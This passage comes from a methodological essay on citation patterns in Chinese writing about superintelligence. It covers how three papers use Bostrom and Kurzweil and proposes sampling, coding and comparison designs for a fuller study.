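| Suo and colleagues, 2024 | Not cited | Two works in English: the date 2045; exponential growth |

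Both papers that cite Bostrom use the English edition, although the Chinese edition had been out for years and Zhai and Peng had used it in 2016. Neither paper cites him for the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence or the treacherous turn.

Of the 18 works Han Shuifa cites, 16 are foreign, but his main argument owes little to Bostrom. He argues that people are still evolving, now with the help of gene editing and implants, and that competition from intelligent machines would push them further. He thinks pessimists overlook this when they imagine a weakening human mind building ever stronger machines. He adds that if people stopped developing, AI would stay at its present level and could threaten nobody. That holds only if machines cannot improve themselves, and Good's argument is about machines that can.

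He mentions Bostrom's singleton only to present Yorick Wilks's objection that the idea amounts to science fiction. He also narrows the concept to a world with a single superintelligence, leaving out world governments. His Chinese word for it, 独孤体 (roughly "solitary body"), is unusual enough to help identify later authors who read him.

Wang and Ma cite pages 162 to 172 of Bostrom's 2014 edition for the three forms of superintelligence (faster minds, large groups of minds and minds of higher quality). In that edition, the forms appear several chapters before motivation selection, which is on pages 138 to 143, so Wang and Ma must have used a file with different page numbers, probably an e-book. Anyone who later cites the same pages for the same forms may have copied the reference from Wang and Ma.

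They cite Kurzweil only once, in the introduction, for the date 2045, but their argument also relies on his forecast. Much later, without citing him again, they write that the prediction of the singularity means superintelligence will inevitably appear. This is a weak premise, because a prediction is not evidence that the predicted event will happen, and their own argument from the philosophy of mind shows at most that a conscious superintelligence is possible.

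Suo and colleagues rely on Kurzweil most openly. They accept his Law of Accelerating Returns and support it with a history of inventions, from the mastery of fire to the internet, in which the gaps keep getting shorter. Such a list is poor evidence, since people remember more of the recent past and can choose which inventions to include. None of the paper's 69 references is in Chinese. However, the abstract presents Kurzweil's date as something that "scientists predict", so a reader of the abstract alone would not learn that it came from him.

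The same paper includes a survey of 287 students at Taiyuan University of Technology, most of them in courses related to AI. Nearly 60% had read popular science or science fiction about AI. Students who later write about superintelligence may get their ideas from such books without citing them.

These three papers are far too few to represent the literature. Even if they were a random sample, two of the three citing Bostrom would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

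### Choosing the texts

A full study would need a corpus of Chinese texts about machines that might surpass or replace people. Journal articles alone would not be enough, because the early warnings by Liu Yidong and Jiang Xiaoyuan appeared in a magazine and a newspaper. The corpus should also include work that Chinese authors publish in English. Of the 8,439 papers Wuhan University Library found in the international indexes, 1,159 came from China, and a search limited to Chinese-language texts would miss the Shanxi paper.

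The researchers should search full texts for all the rival Chinese terms for superintelligence, the singularity and existential risk, and for ordinary words for losing control, enslavement and extinction. Han Shuifa raises the danger on his first page that a superintelligence might enslave or destroy humanity, but his keywords are AI, humanism, human nature and evolution. Wang Yanyu warns about strong AI, but none of his five keywords is "strong AI" or "superintelligence". A keyword search for those terms would miss both papers.

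The search terms must not include Bostrom's or Kurzweil's name, because a corpus of texts that mention Bostrom would contain many citations of him whatever the rest of the literature looked like.

A count of Chinese papers has to exclude translations of foreign ones. In May 2026 the journal of Jishou University printed *人工智能的隐晦政治* ("The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence") by Federico Cugurullo (2026), an Italian geographer who works in Dublin. He argues that AI escaping human control is a myth and that a few powerful groups control AI. Three of his 102 notes cite Bostrom and two cite Yudkowsky. A careless count would include him among the Chinese critics of Bostrom, although only the translation is Chinese. The same journal also printed a translated German paper on AI and criminal responsibility in 2022. The character 译 ("translated by") beside a name usually identifies such papers.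 The researchers should list them separately, because a Chinese author could encounter Bostrom's ideas in them without reading his book.

The researchers would need a random sample of about 384 texts to estimate, within five percentage points and with 95% confidence, what share cite Bostrom. For a corpus the size of Han Ning's 1,365 papers, 300 would be enough. They should also draw a similar sample of Western papers, because a finding that half of the Chinese authors cited Bostrom would mean something different if a tenth of Western authors did so than if nearly all of them did.

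### Coding rules and coders

Each entry in the data should be a citation with the claim it supports. Coders would record the author, edition and language of the cited work, and whether the citing text uses it for background, for a definition, or for an argument it adopts or rejects.

| Rule | A case that requires it |
|---|---|
| Credit the author of a chapter, not the editor of the book | Han Shuifa discusses Yudkowsky, but the note names only the editors, Bostrom and Ćirković |
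| Treat all printings of a book as one work | Bostrom's Oxford edition appears with the dates 2014, 2015 and 2017 |
| Record where a work was first written, as well as its language | Xie and colleagues list a paper by Ferraz and Del Nero under a Chinese title |
| Follow a borrowed claim through the whole text | Wang and Ma return to the singularity without repeating the reference |
| Record distinctive ideas that have no source | Han Shuifa mentions the coming singularity but cites nobody for it |

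Two people should code every text independently. They should map its argument from a copy with the notes and names removed before looking at its citations. Otherwise a coder who has just seen Bostrom's name may find his premises where they are barely present.

The share of citations that two coders label the same way can overstate their reliability, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose each coder labels 80 of 100 citations "background" and the other 20 "argument". If they assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on about 68. If they actually agree on 90, that is 22 more than chance would produce, out of a possible 32, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.69. Many researchers want at least 0.8, and by that standard the coders would need clearer rules and another trial.

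### Texts from before 2011

The most useful comparison would be with Chinese texts from before October 2011, when Kurzweil's book came out in Chinese. They could show which premises Chinese authors reached without that translation or Bostrom's book. Such texts date back to at least 1978, when the journal Philosophical Researches printed a philosophical discussion of AI by Chen Bu (陈步). But Chinese authors already had access to Western ideas before 2011, since much of the English literature was in print. The researchers should therefore separately analyse texts from before 1997, the date of Bostrom's first paper on superintelligence.

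A comparison group of early texts would help researchers measure how strongly a shared pattern suggests borrowing. Suppose 2 of 100 early texts and 30 of 100 later texts that cite Bostrom describe a machine that behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel. The pattern would be 15 times as common in the later texts, but AlphaGo, ChatGPT or films could still explain the increase. Researchers would therefore also need later texts by writers with no known exposure to Bostrom. If 28 of 100 of those texts contained the pattern, the citations would explain very little of the increase. If only 3 did, borrowing would be the likelier explanation.

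The early group may turn out to be small, which would limit what researchers can conclude from a pattern's absence. If they found 40 texts and none showed the pattern, its true frequency among such texts could still be as high as 7%.
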